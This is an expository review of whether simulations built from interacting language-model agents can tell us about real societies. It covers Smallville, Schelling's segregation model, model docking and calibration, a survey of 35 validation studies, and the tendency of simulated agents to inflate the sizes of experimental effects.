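# External Validity of Language-Model Agent Societies as Evidence about Real Social Dynamics

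## What agent societies are and what they are asked to show

An agent society is a set of interacting programs, each of which uses a large language model to choose what a simulated or real-world actor says and does. In recent years researchers have built agent societies in the form of small towns, markets, social networks and warring states, and have drawn conclusions from them about gossip, polarization, cooperation and public policy. The external validity of a result from an agent society is the degree to which it also holds, or would hold, for the people, places or systems that the researcher wants to describe.

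Agent-based modeling predates language models. In an agent-based model, group patterns arise from the actions of many separate agents, and modelers traditionally wrote those actions as explicit rules, such as "buy if the price falls below this threshold". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says such simulations are usually used to try out hypotheses about people where real experiments would be difficult or costly. It identifies two obstacles that have held the work back, computing cost and the difficulty of checking that the behavior is realistic. Language-model agents seem to help with realism because they talk, carry background knowledge and play distinct characters. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that the agents seem more lifelike, but that there are reasons to expect that checking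 them against the world will get harder.

### How a language-model agent works

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the passage and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same input can produce different output on different runs. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and be helpful, which also makes the people it simulates rather agreeable.

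The text given to the model is called the prompt. The model keeps no record of earlier exchanges by itself, so every prompt must include whatever information about the agent's past the model is meant to use. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that assembles the prompt. It inserts a persona, which describes who the agent is supposed to be, including age, job, politics and friends. It also keeps a memory, typically a file of past events in plain language, and copies the entries that seem useful into the prompt. The software then uses the model to generate what this person does next and turns the output into an action, such as moving a figure across a map or publishing a post.

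Other agents nearby, or further down the feed, receive that action as an observation. Their software stores it and includes it in their next prompts, so one agent's output becomes another's input. Without this loop, the agents would just be separate chatbots. The loop also lets small oddities spread. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a slight change in one agent's answer can lead to a different message, then a different memory for another agent, and after many rounds a different outcome for the whole group.

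### The town of 2023

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) started much of this work. It put 25 agents into Smallville, a village in the style of the computer game The Sims, and ran the simulation on gpt-3.5-turbo. Newer models have long since overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo, but many later simulations use the same design components.

Each character began as one paragraph. John Lin keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbor Sam Moore is a kind man; the software split the paragraph into phrases and stored each as a first memory. Since the file soon grew too long for the prompt, the software gave every entry a score and passed on the highest that fitted:

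$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the software last retrieved the entry. Importance is the language model's rating of the entry from 1 to 10 (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush on a date). Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the entry and the present situation, calculated from numerical representations of the two texts. Two or three times a game day, the software also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories and stored them. It had the model plan each day in blocks and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes, because without a plan one character ate lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1.

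Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and another, Sam, the intention of running for mayor. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew of the party and eight knew of the candidacy. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of a possible 300. Five of the 12 agents besides Isabella who knew of the party came to it. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, and four said in interviews that they were interested but had made no plan to go.

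Nobody compared these numbers with a real village, so the last detail, though lifelike, doesn't show that the agents behave as real villagers would. In the formal evaluation, 100 people ranked interview answers by how believable they were. The full design rated highest, at 29.89, followed by versions without some of the memory functions, at 26.88 and 25.64. Answers by human crowdworkers, who had watched a replay of an agent's life and then wrote in its voice, scored 22.95, and a version with no access to memory scored 21.21. Since the human answers came fourth of five, the scale measures something other than closeness to humans. The low score doesn't reflect badly on the workers, who were playing fictional characters, and Park and colleagues did not present their answers as the best that people could do.

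Park and colleagues also reported that the agents were too polite and too cooperative, which they attributed to instruction tuning. Isabella received suggestions for a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, rarely said no, and eventually said she liked English literature. Anyone using Smallville to estimate how fast news spreads would have to ask how much of the spread came from this excessive politeness and cooperation. The evaluation suits the stated aim of creating believable characters for interactive software well enough. But Park and colleagues also listed testing social theories as a possible use, and that requires different evidence.

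### External validity and three things close to it

External validity concerns how far a causal relationship holds when persons, settings, treatments and outcomes vary, a definition that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) takes from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) uses nearly the same four dimensions. The results of a randomized experiment on voters in one state may not carry over to other people, but its subjects are real voters. In an agent society, all four dimensions differ from the real case at once. The persons are programs, the treatment may be a line of text, the outcome is often a score that software assigns to generated posts, and the setting contains only what the programmer included.

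Believability is an observer's impression that the behavior could be human. It is popular and easy to collect. In 22 of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, the main validation was subjective, resting on raters' judgments or on a loose resemblance to known social patterns. An impression of one conversation is very weak evidence of how often such conversations occur or what they lead to.

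Reliability across reruns means getting the same result when the same simulation runs again. Researchers need it because the model's output is partly random, and most of the studies in the review relied on a single run. Still, a hundred identical runs would show only that the program is consistent, not that its results are accurate.

Operational validity, a term from the simulation methodologist Sargent, is closer to external validity. A model has it when its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose across the conditions it is meant for. It is a property of a model relative to a purpose, whereas external validity is a property of a particular conclusion. A simulated platform might reproduce the daily volume of posts well enough for planning server capacity, yet produce a finding about political hostility that doesn't hold for any real people.

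### Two targets

So far, the society outside the simulation has been human, but it can also be made up of AI agents. Companies and individuals now deploy agents to trade, negotiate and post on their behalf, and thousands of agents interact on Moltbook, a social network for agents alone. For a researcher who wants to know how such populations behave, the agents in the laboratory are a sample of them rather than stand-ins for people.

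Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that agent societies should be studied in their own right. Their definition is stricter than common usage. Agents must have their own objectives, which can conflict with those of others, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and be numerous enough and interact for long enough to produce patterns that no single agent explains. A team of coding agents with a planner and a reviewer doesn't qualify, because every role serves one goal. Smallville doesn't qualify either, because its agents had cooperative aims and were too few. In Lee and colleagues' view, nobody has yet built a society that meets all four conditions. Much smaller groups can still be worth studying if companies deploy groups of that size.

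Whether a behavior counts as an error depends on whether the agents are meant to represent people or AI assistants. Isabella's inability to say no is a distortion if she represents a human villager. If she represents assistants that run on the same model and negotiate with one another, it may be the most useful finding in the study, since it could lose people money. A researcher who coaxes agents into human stubbornness makes them better stand-ins for people but less representative of those assistants.

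External validity is not guaranteed even when a study is about AI populations themselves, because deployed agents may run on other models, with other instructions, tools and incentives, and their makers replace them every few months. But the comparison is at least between AI agents and other AI agents, not between AI agents and people. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that research on how AI behaves and research that uses AI for social science have developed in separate fields, with different standards of evidence and little exchange. That makes it easy to apply a result about AI agents to people, or the reverse, without a new argument that it holds there.

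### The links of an inference to human society

To get from a simulated result to a conclusion about people, a researcher has to rely on several assumptions:

1. A single agent responds to a situation as a person would.
2. The agents differ from one another as much as people do, and in the same ways.
3. They influence one another as people do.
4. The simulated setting contains whatever drives the result in the real one.
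5. The result survives design choices that correspond to nothing in the world, such as the layout of a prompt.

Suppose a social media company ranks its feed by predicted engagement and wants to know whether a chronological feed would reduce hostility between political camps. A researcher builds a thousand agents with personas from a political survey, connects them in a follower network and tests both feeds. Hostility is a third lower with the chronological feed. Should the company expect the same reduction among its real users?

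Simulations of social media may first go wrong at the level of the individual user. An agent processes every post in its prompt and replies sensibly, whereas a person scrolls past most posts and stops at one for reasons they couldn't explain. If ranking affects people mainly through attention, the simulated effect has some other cause. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) warns that a convincing transcript can come from the wrong decision process in this way. Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers who simulate platforms tend to check whether the synthetic posts read like real ones, although the effect of an algorithm depends far more on when and how users react.

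A simulation can also mislead when each agent resembles a typical user, because typical users may not cause the behavior being studied. For example, a few hundred obsessive posters might cause most of the hostility on the real platform. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, describe a pull toward an "average persona", which reduces the differences within a simulated population. A thousand agents can then match the platform's average opinion without including any obsessive posters.

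Even if a simulation includes obsessive users, they also have to argue the way people do. Agents with a helpful assistant's habits may thank each other for their perspectives after two replies, where people would argue for a week and draw in their friends. Taillandier and colleagues add that safety training can keep agents from acting out conflict at all, so researchers underestimate the outcomes they are worried about. Hostility would then be too low under both feeds, and researchers could learn little from the difference between them.

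The simulated setting can be too bare. Real users who find the new feed dull may leave, and publishers who lose readers may start posting every ten minutes. Neither can happen in a simulator that has no publishers and no way to leave. Li and Tao argue that rules, incentives and ranking systems are often the main cause of a collective outcome, and that conversation matters less. A simulator that lacks them can represent the company's change only by telling agents in the prompt that their feed is chronological, which is a poor substitute for showing them posts in that order.

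Last, a colleague rewrites the personas as tables instead of paragraphs, with the same facts, and the reduction disappears even though nothing about the voters has changed. Ye and colleagues observe that few researchers test for such format effects, because most assume that two texts with the same meaning will have the same effect on the model. The check requires no human data, but the extra runs cost money. Passing it does not establish the other links, since a simulation may give the same wrong answer in every format.

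The five don't all have to hold perfectly every time, since errors sometimes cancel. Larooij and Törnberg, despite their criticism, defend the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation even though its agents don't resemble real people, because the process it isolates is simple enough to occur in many places. How much has to hold depends on what the researcher claims.

### Three strengths of claim

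Ye and colleagues sort claims into three kinds and ask for more evidence for stronger claims. The weakest kind is that a simulation suggests a hypothesis worth testing, such as that chronological feeds may reduce hostility. Even then, the pattern should not depend on a single prompt, model or random draw. But most of the links can be weak, because the hypothesis will be tested later with people.

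A claim about mechanism explains why the outcome occurs, for instance that engagement ranking raises hostility by pushing angry posts to the top. According to Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, a researcher making such a claim must first define the phenomenon precisely enough to tell whether the simulation has produced it. Producing it shows one of possibly many ways it could arise. A slide rule, in an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Craver, multiplies correctly but not in the way most people do. The researcher must therefore also state which part of the program represents which part of the world, and provide evidence that could prove the match wrong, such as opinions taken from survey data or a run with the ranking switched off.

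The strongest claim is a prediction of what a policy will do. Ye and colleagues rank it highest because readers may treat a simulated effect as a forecast and act on it. Zhao and colleagues are more reluctant to place prediction and explanation on a single scale. A barometer helps predict the weather without causing it, and a simulation with the wrong mechanism could likewise forecast hostility on platforms similar to those where its earlier forecasts were correct. For the company's question, the two views have much the same implication. If nobody has tried the new feed, there are no successful forecasts to rely on, so the researcher needs good reason to think that the simulation includes the right causes. Even a correct account of the mechanism does not establish whether the reduction would be a third or a thirtieth, which the company will also want to know.

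## How agent-based models are tested against the world

Agent-based modelers debated what a simulated mechanism can prove long before agents used language models. Much of that debate goes back to Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard.

### Mild preferences and segregated cities

Two groups of agents occupy a grid with some empty cells. Each agent has a tolerance, the largest share of neighbors from the other group that it accepts. If *s* is the share of neighbors from its own group and *T* its tolerance, the rule is

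$$\text{move if } 1 - s > T, \text{ otherwise stay}$$

and an agent that moves goes to the nearest vacant cell that satisfies it.

If *T* is one half, an agent with eight neighbors stays as long as at least four are like it, so an evenly mixed district would suit everyone. But a random arrangement is never quite even, so some agent has three similar neighbors and five different ones, and it leaves. Each of the three then has one fewer similar neighbor, which may push its share below one half. Wherever the first agent settles, it adds to a local majority and makes the other group more likely to leave. After many such moves, the grid consists of large single-group blocks, even though no agent required all its neighbors to be like it.

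Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, rebuilt the model with 150 agents in each group and 100 empty cells. Their agents moved to a random vacant cell instead of the nearest good one, and clusters still formed. Tang and Törnberg then varied how much similarity the agents demanded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clustering was strongest between 0.5 and 0.6 and weakest below 0.1 and above 0.7. Above 0.7, the agents are so demanding that they never settle, and the grid stays disordered.

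Schelling showed that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a population, but not that they segregated Chicago. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the journal version of their review, point out that the model leaves out the usual explanations, such as structural racism, white flight and redlining (the refusal of lenders to give mortgages in Black neighborhoods). These could produce the same map. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs evidence that the map doesn't contain, such as mortgage records or surveys of what racial mix residents would accept. The cause matters for policy because fair lending might do a lot to integrate a city that lenders segregated, but rather little if residents' preferences keep it segregated.

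### Verification, calibration and fresh data

Verification means checking that the program does what its author says it does. It comes first because a bug can be mistaken for a discovery. Larooij and Törnberg recall that researchers who tried to replicate older agent-based models almost always failed, and that some published findings turned out to be software errors. Schelling's rule is easy to verify because a programmer can put an agent next to five unlike neighbors and see whether it moves. With a language-model agent, the programmer can verify the memory file and the map this way, but has no written rule to check the agent's choices against.

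Calibration means using data from the real system to set a model's parameters. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) compares the methods economists use. In Werker and Brenner's method, the modeler gives each parameter a range based on existing evidence, using a wide range where the evidence is poor. The modeler then runs the model across these ranges and keeps the settings whose output best fits the observed data. Finally, the modeler, sometimes with the help of historians, looks for features that the remaining versions share, on the theory that these probably hold in the real system too.

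"Indirect calibration" begins with an aggregate regularity, such as low unemployment when there are many job vacancies. The modeler builds the agents from what is known about real firms and workers, discards every combination of parameters that fails to reproduce the regularity, and studies the rest. "History-friendly" modelers instead fit their models to the history of one industry. Windrum and colleagues object that the best-known example, on the shift from mainframes to personal computers, mostly fits the history of IBM. They also warn that calibration draws modelers toward what has already been measured. How people understand their own situation is hard to measure, so models tend to leave it out.

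A good fit to the data used for calibration is weak evidence, because the modeler chose the model's parameters to produce that fit. A harder test uses data that the modeler held back. In 2007 Windrum and colleagues found that economists using agent-based models seldom ran this test and mostly reproduced historical statistics. Liu and colleagues, whose simulation of online shoppers is one of the 35 studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review, did hold data back. They gave each agent part of a real customer's Amazon history and compared the agent's purchases with the rest of that history.

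Even so, held-back purchases from the same shop test only whether the simulation works under the same conditions. The social media company considering a chronological feed needs to test whether its simulation still works when conditions change. It could calibrate the simulation on users' behavior before an earlier change to the ranking, then check whether it predicts what those users did afterwards.

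### Sensitivity analysis and what it costs

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeler varies the inputs and measures how much the results change. The modeler runs the program many times at one setting, records the mean and spread of the outcome, and repeats this for many other settings. Windrum and colleagues ask modelers to vary at least the parameters, the starting conditions and the random draws. They add less obvious choices, including the kind of random noise and the order in which agents act. Ye and colleagues propose audits for agent societies that extend the idea to prompts and models.

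Larooij and Törnberg worked out what this costs with language models. If 100 agents each have ten interactions per step, a run of 100 steps makes 100,000 calls to the model. With 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, at June 2025 prices, one run costs $5 on the small GPT-4.1 nano and $100 on the larger GPT-4.1. Testing two parameters at ten values each, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which cost $5,000 on the small model and $100,000 on the large one. (Larooij and Törnberg give half a million for the large model, but their own prices yield the lower figure.) Prices fall, but each further parameter with ten values multiplies the bill by ten. Real projects can also be much bigger. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulation of 19,235 agents that took about 275,000 calls for a single run of 15 steps, even though the software handled similar agents in batches. Schelling's model costs almost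 nothing to run, so its users can easily afford to repeat runs.

### Rebuilding a model to see whether the result survives

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tested whether two separately built models give the same results. They called this docking, after spacecraft, and found only one earlier team that had reported trying it.

Robert Axelrod's model of culture consists of villages on a square grid. Each village has several cultural attributes, such as dress or language, each with several possible values. At every step the program randomly picks a village, one of its neighbors and one attribute. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first village copies its neighbor's value for another attribute on which they differ. Similar neighbors therefore grow more similar, while neighbors with nothing in common never influence each other.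 The run ends when every pair of neighbors shares either all attributes or none. Axelrod's most surprising finding was that the number of cultural regions left at the end rises and then falls as grid size increases.

The other model, Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, is a much larger program whose agents move, eat, trade and fight. Epstein and Axtell worked from a draft of Axelrod's article, deliberately without his source code. They switched off movement and added his copying rule. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two programs' results were statistically indistinguishable. On the largest grid compared, however, Axelrod's program ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23.

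The results had differed because the two programs ordered turns differently. Axelrod's program drew a village at random each time, so one village might act twice before another had acted once. Sugarscape went through a shuffled list and gave each village one turn. The team had noticed this difference beforehand and judged it too small to matter. After they removed it, the two models agreed on all 12 comparisons.

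Axtell and colleagues distinguish three degrees of agreement between models. Two models may produce identical numbers, which is unlikely when chance plays a part. They may produce distributions that statistical tests can't tell apart, or they may only show the same relationship, such as the rise and fall in the number of regions. Sugarscape showed this rise and fall even before the correction. Axtell and colleagues point out that the second standard is flawed because fewer runs make differences harder to detect, which makes it easier to declare the models equivalent.

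The exercise took the two programmers about 60 hours. It also showed that lasting diversity in Axelrod's model depends on agents staying in place. When Axtell and Epstein let the agents move around, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. This matters to anyone applying the model to a mobile population. Docking does not test whether real villages copy one another this way, and Axtell and colleagues did not offer it as a replacement for comparison with the world.

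*SocioVerse2* describes a similar exercise in which language-model agents reproduced the group dynamics of most of the classic rule-based models tested. The agents did less well when a rule needed exact arithmetic, such as calculating the gap between cars in a traffic model. The successes show that the agents can carry out a modeler's rule, but they are not evidence that people follow it.

Docking also showed how much a published description leaves out. The four researchers had to meet to clear up ambiguities in Axelrod's text. Two months later, Axtell found that the active agent changed its neighbor in Sugarscape but changed itself in Axelrod's model, a difference that affected villages at the edge of the grid.

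Ten years later the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues published a standard format for such descriptions, known as ODD, for overview, design concepts and details. The overview states the model's purpose, its kinds of agents with their variables, and the order in which things happen, where the difference in turns would have shown up. The design concepts include what agents can sense and where chance enters. The details give the starting state, any input data and the full rule for each process. Heckbert, in *Experimental Economics and Agent-based Modelling*, reports that in the year they published ODD, Grimm and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet established a general framework for designing, testing and analyzing these models.

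For an agent society, a full description would also need to include the exact prompts, the version of the language model and the settings for its random draws. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) presents software for this purpose, which keeps design choices in configuration files rather than in code and saves the random seeds and a log of events with each run. This makes an independent rebuild much easier, as long as the company that runs the language model keeps it available.

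### Several mechanisms for one pattern

A language model wrote the rule for Tang and Törnberg's version of Schelling's model, and the rule differs from Schelling's. It takes a weighted sum of the share of similar neighbors and the share of empty cells nearby, and the agent moves if the sum is too low. An agent surrounded by the other group may therefore stay if there is enough empty space around it, while under Schelling's rule it would have to move. Clusters form under both rules, so a researcher who saw only the clusters couldn't tell which rule had produced them.

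Models with different assumptions can reproduce the same data, which economists call the identification problem. Windrum and colleagues give the example of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's evolutionary growth model, which reproduces the paths of output, capital, labor and wages over time. Conventional growth theory reproduces them too, with very different assumptions about behavior, because many combinations of individual behavior add up to the same total. Another problem is that there is only one real history to compare with a model's output. If a model produces a hundred histories of an industry and one of them resembles the real one, nobody knows whether the real one was typical of what could have happened.

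Windrum and colleagues concluded that reproducing a pattern doesn't necessarily explain it, and they suggested two ways to rule out candidate explanations. The first is to require a model to reproduce many facts at once. Grimm and other ecologists developed this into a method called pattern-oriented modeling, in which several patterns at different levels, each weak evidence alone, together eliminate most of the candidate rules. A model of segregation might have to match the map, the yearly number of moves and the kinds of household that leave first. A rule that gets the map right by accident will probably get one of the others wrong. The second way is to test the agents' rules directly, for instance in laboratory experiments with people, and use only those that pass.

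They still expected more than one candidate model to survive testing. A modeler may then learn what general forces are at work without finding the one true model. Ten years later, *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reported substantial advances in the methods.

Agent societies can also produce good forecasts through the wrong mechanism. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper, argues that a researcher substituting simulated people for real ones therefore needs an identification strategy, meaning a reason why the evidence favors one process over its rivals. In the company's case, hostility might fall under a chronological feed because users see fewer angry posts, or because the most active posters lose their audience and give up. Either explanation would fit a drop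 of a third, but the two would lead to different expectations for a year later, when those posters have found another way to be seen.

### Simple models, detailed models and where language-model agents fall

Modelers disagree about how much to put into a model. One camp follows the motto "Keep it simple, stupid" and adds complications one at a time. The other follows "Keep it descriptive, stupid" and starts with everything the evidence suggests, then removes what turns out not to matter. Axelrod, in the first camp, held that a model meant to help us understand a basic process needs simple assumptions, not realistic detail. Others worry that a simple model may leave out whatever drives the result in the case being studied.

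Adding detail to a model also creates problems. Windrum and colleagues note that a model with enough adjustable parts can produce any result, and that its author can no longer tell which assumption led to which outcome. Replying to them in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Moss (2008) places models on a spectrum from theory-driven to evidence-driven and asks which tests suit each end. This approach seems right, since nobody should reject a theoretical model like Schelling's for leaving out the details of a real city.

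Like descriptive models, language-model agents contain a lot of detail. But a descriptive modeler includes a detail because somebody observed it in the people being modeled, and can remove it to see what changes. The detail in a language-model agent comes from training text about people in general, and most of it can't be removed. Larooij and Törnberg therefore place these simulations between the two camps, with neither the simplicity of a formal model nor the evidence behind a data-driven one. They conclude that the simulations appear unable to contribute either theory or empirical findings, although they suggest using them to try out ideas at an early stage.

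That conclusion is somewhat too harsh about theory. Human subjects are also opaque, but psychologists learn about causes by changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. A researcher can do the same with a thousand agents and two feeds, and learn how the feed affects those agents. Generalizing from the agents to people is harder than generalizing from a psychologist's subjects, who are at least human.

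Tang and Törnberg propose using the language model outside the simulation, to generate variables and rules that a person reads and corrects before ordinary code runs the agents. Others can then inspect the rules again, and runs take almost no compute. Their success with Schelling's model is only modest support, as they acknowledge, because descriptions of that model are probably in the training data and the language model may have reproduced them.

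### How 35 simulations were checked

Larooij and Törnberg searched a publication database in March 2025 and followed up reference lists. They kept 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact and are meant to represent human social behavior. They sorted the studies' validation methods into main and supporting ones. Some studies had more than one main method, so the counts for main methods add up to more than 35.

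| Method of validation | Main | Supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment by experts, crowdworkers or a language model | 12 | 2 |
| Loose comparison with known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Informal comparison with other models | 1 | 3 |
| Statistical comparison with other models | 1 | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Fifteen studies used only subjective methods. In some of them the judge was a language model, which Larooij and Törnberg call circular because such models tend to favor their own output. Comparison with known patterns can be very loose. Williams and colleagues, for example, noted that their agents stayed at home during a simulated epidemic, broadly as people did during COVID-19, but agents who overreacted threefold would also fit that description.

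About half of the studies compared their output with outside data in some objective way, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based work. But they often compared the wrong thing, such as the style of simulated posts. Larooij and Törnberg require three things for operational validity: a test of the mechanism or outcome that the model is about, evidence from human data or preregistered experiments, and results from more than one run. They do not count the studies that met this standard, saying only that even those with objective measures rarely did. Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run, which is enough to fail it.

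One person did all the coding, so another reader might put a few studies in different rows. The search is also old for a fast-growing field. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) mentions 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from the first three months of 2026. A separate review of 21 studies, in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), found a similar weakness. Most researchers compared averages with human data, and fewer compared the spread.

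Larooij and Törnberg believe that language models make validation harder for several reasons besides cost. Nobody can trace why a given prompt led to a given action, so researchers can't tell which assumption caused a wrong result. The agents may act out stereotypes of the groups they represent. They may also repeat published findings from their training data, in which case an echo chamber in the simulation is poor evidence that the simulated process creates echo chambers. They become erratic in situations unlike anything in that data, such as the introduction of an untried policy. Calibration now consists mostly of rewording the prompt until the agents seem believable.

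### The case for richer agents

Social scientists complained for decades that rule-based agents have no beliefs, memories or stories, a complaint that language-model agents address. In a real city, people who hear that a district is "changing" may sell before any neighbor has moved. Schelling's agents see only the adjacent cells, and a modeler who wanted to add the rumor would have to decide beforehand how much each phrase counts. An agent that processes language can respond to the phrase itself. Larooij and Törnberg concede this advantage in the earlier version of their review, since simple rules struggle to capture how people notice social patterns, name them and build institutions around them, and how those patterns then affect people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* goes further and describes the simulations as already usable for exploratory research and for building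 theories.

Critics' second complaint about rule-based agents was that too little evidence connected them to real people, and richer behavior doesn't resolve it. In one of the 35 studies, Yang and colleagues simulated the herd effect on Reddit, where an early like or dislike sways later votes. Their agents showed a stronger effect than people do. That may be good enough for a theorist looking for ideas, but anyone using the simulation to estimate how much a platform would gain by hiding early votes would get too high a figure.

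*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, urges researchers to consolidate the field before expanding it further. It warns that unvalidated simulators may enter high-stakes use too early, and calls for shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluation procedures, grounded in social science and the study of complex systems. Windrum and colleagues asked for an agreed minimal protocol in 2007, but Larooij and Törnberg observe that few modelers adopted the frameworks others proposed. The new call may fare better because machine-learning researchers are more used to competing on common benchmarks. The position paper plans its program around specific problems, each with its own benchmark, which is more useful than a single score because a simulator can pass for one purpose and fail for another.

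## Simulated individuals compared with real survey and experiment participants

Errors in individual agents can carry over into an agent society, so it makes sense to test the agents alone first. A researcher gives them the same text and questions that people received in an earlier study and compares the answers. This is also the easiest part to test, because the agents don't interact and no answer affects the next. Researchers have done this for hundreds of experiments, with results that seem to contradict each other. Language models are good at predicting which of two messages will persuade more people, much worse at predicting by how much, and often bad at predicting what a particular person will answer.

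### Which effects occur and which are larger

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, ask everyone the same questions and measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between the groups' average answers. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 the texts and questions with descriptions of hypothetical Americans, and calculated the simulated effects in the same way as the real ones. They measured the correlation between the two, which is 1 if the simulated effects rise exactly in line with the real ones and 0 if there is no such relationship.

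A July 2026 *Nature* paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reports a strong correlation between the effects GPT-4 predicted and those measured in experiments, about as strong as for pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have been repeating known findings. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

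But the simulated effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary on the paper by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. The correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments for the same problem at once, such as twenty different reminders to get a flu shot. The real effects of these similar treatments probably lie close together, which would make them harder to rank than effects from unrelated experiments. The social media company would face a similar problem in choosing among several new feeds, since they are all versions of one product and aim at the same outcome.

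In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) replaced the participants in 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and counted how many of the published main effects and interactions reappeared. A main effect would be angry headlines increasing sharing, and an interaction would be angry headlines increasing it more among committed partisans than among other people. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the effect sizes. A later version of the study covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

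Cui and colleagues also found statistically significant effects among the agents where the human participants had shown none. A difference is significant if chance alone would seldom produce one at least as large, and smaller differences can reach significance when there are more respondents or their answers vary less. Agents' answers tend to vary less than people's, and researchers can add more agents cheaply, so even a trivial difference can become significant. Researchers who screen ideas with agents should therefore expect some of the effects they find to be absent in people.

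In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 133 findings from 45 experiments in the *Journal of Marketing*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to create 19,447 personas, matched each study's sample in size and makeup, and showed the personas the original advertisements, including the images. The personas reproduced 76% of the 111 main effects but only 27% of the 22 interactions. The study excluded experiments that measured physical behavior, such as later purchases. The lead author works at the company Viewpoints AI.

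Both groups of researchers compared agents with published findings, which are not always true of people. Yeykelis and colleagues cite a project that repeated psychology studies with new human participants and replicated only 39% of them. If a published effect was a fluke, an agent that reproduces it is scored as accurate even though people don't show the effect. Some of the agents' failures to reproduce interactions may also reflect errors in the original studies, because measuring interactions well takes larger samples than measuring main effects. The archive that Ashokkumar and colleagues used is less prone to these problems because its experiments were large and preregistered, meaning that the researchers had filed their plans in advance.

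The poor results for interactions matter a lot for agent societies because a simulated platform has to correctly identify which users react most to a new feed, especially if a few obsessive posters cause most of the hostility.

### Why a perfect correlation can go with wrong effect sizes

Suppose the company has five candidate feeds, which would reduce hostility among real users by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on a 100-point scale. Its simulation gives reductions of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. If *x* stands for the real effects, the simulated ones are 2*x*, and the correlation between them is

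$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x, 2x)}{\operatorname{SD}(x)\,\operatorname{SD}(2x)} = \frac{2\operatorname{Var}(x)}{2\operatorname{Var}(x)} = 1$$

The correlation is perfect, although every simulated effect is twice its true size. If the company only wants to know which feed is best, the simulation gives the right answer. But if a new feed has to reduce hostility by at least six points to be worth its cost, three of the five would meet that threshold in the simulation and none would in reality, so the company would lose money on any it adopted.

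Inflated effects can also lead researchers to recruit too few real people for a later study. A researcher needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who expects 0.4 would recruit only about 98 per group. If the real effect is 0.2, that study would have less than a one in three chance of detecting it.

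Current models still inflate effect sizes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since rerun their simulations on Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 US adults for five experiments and built an agent to represent each person. The real effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90 standard deviations. Agents given only demographic facts overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and agents also given a long interview and survey answers overestimated them by a factor of 4.9. A researcher who chose a sample size based on effects inflated by a factor of 4.9 would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants needed.

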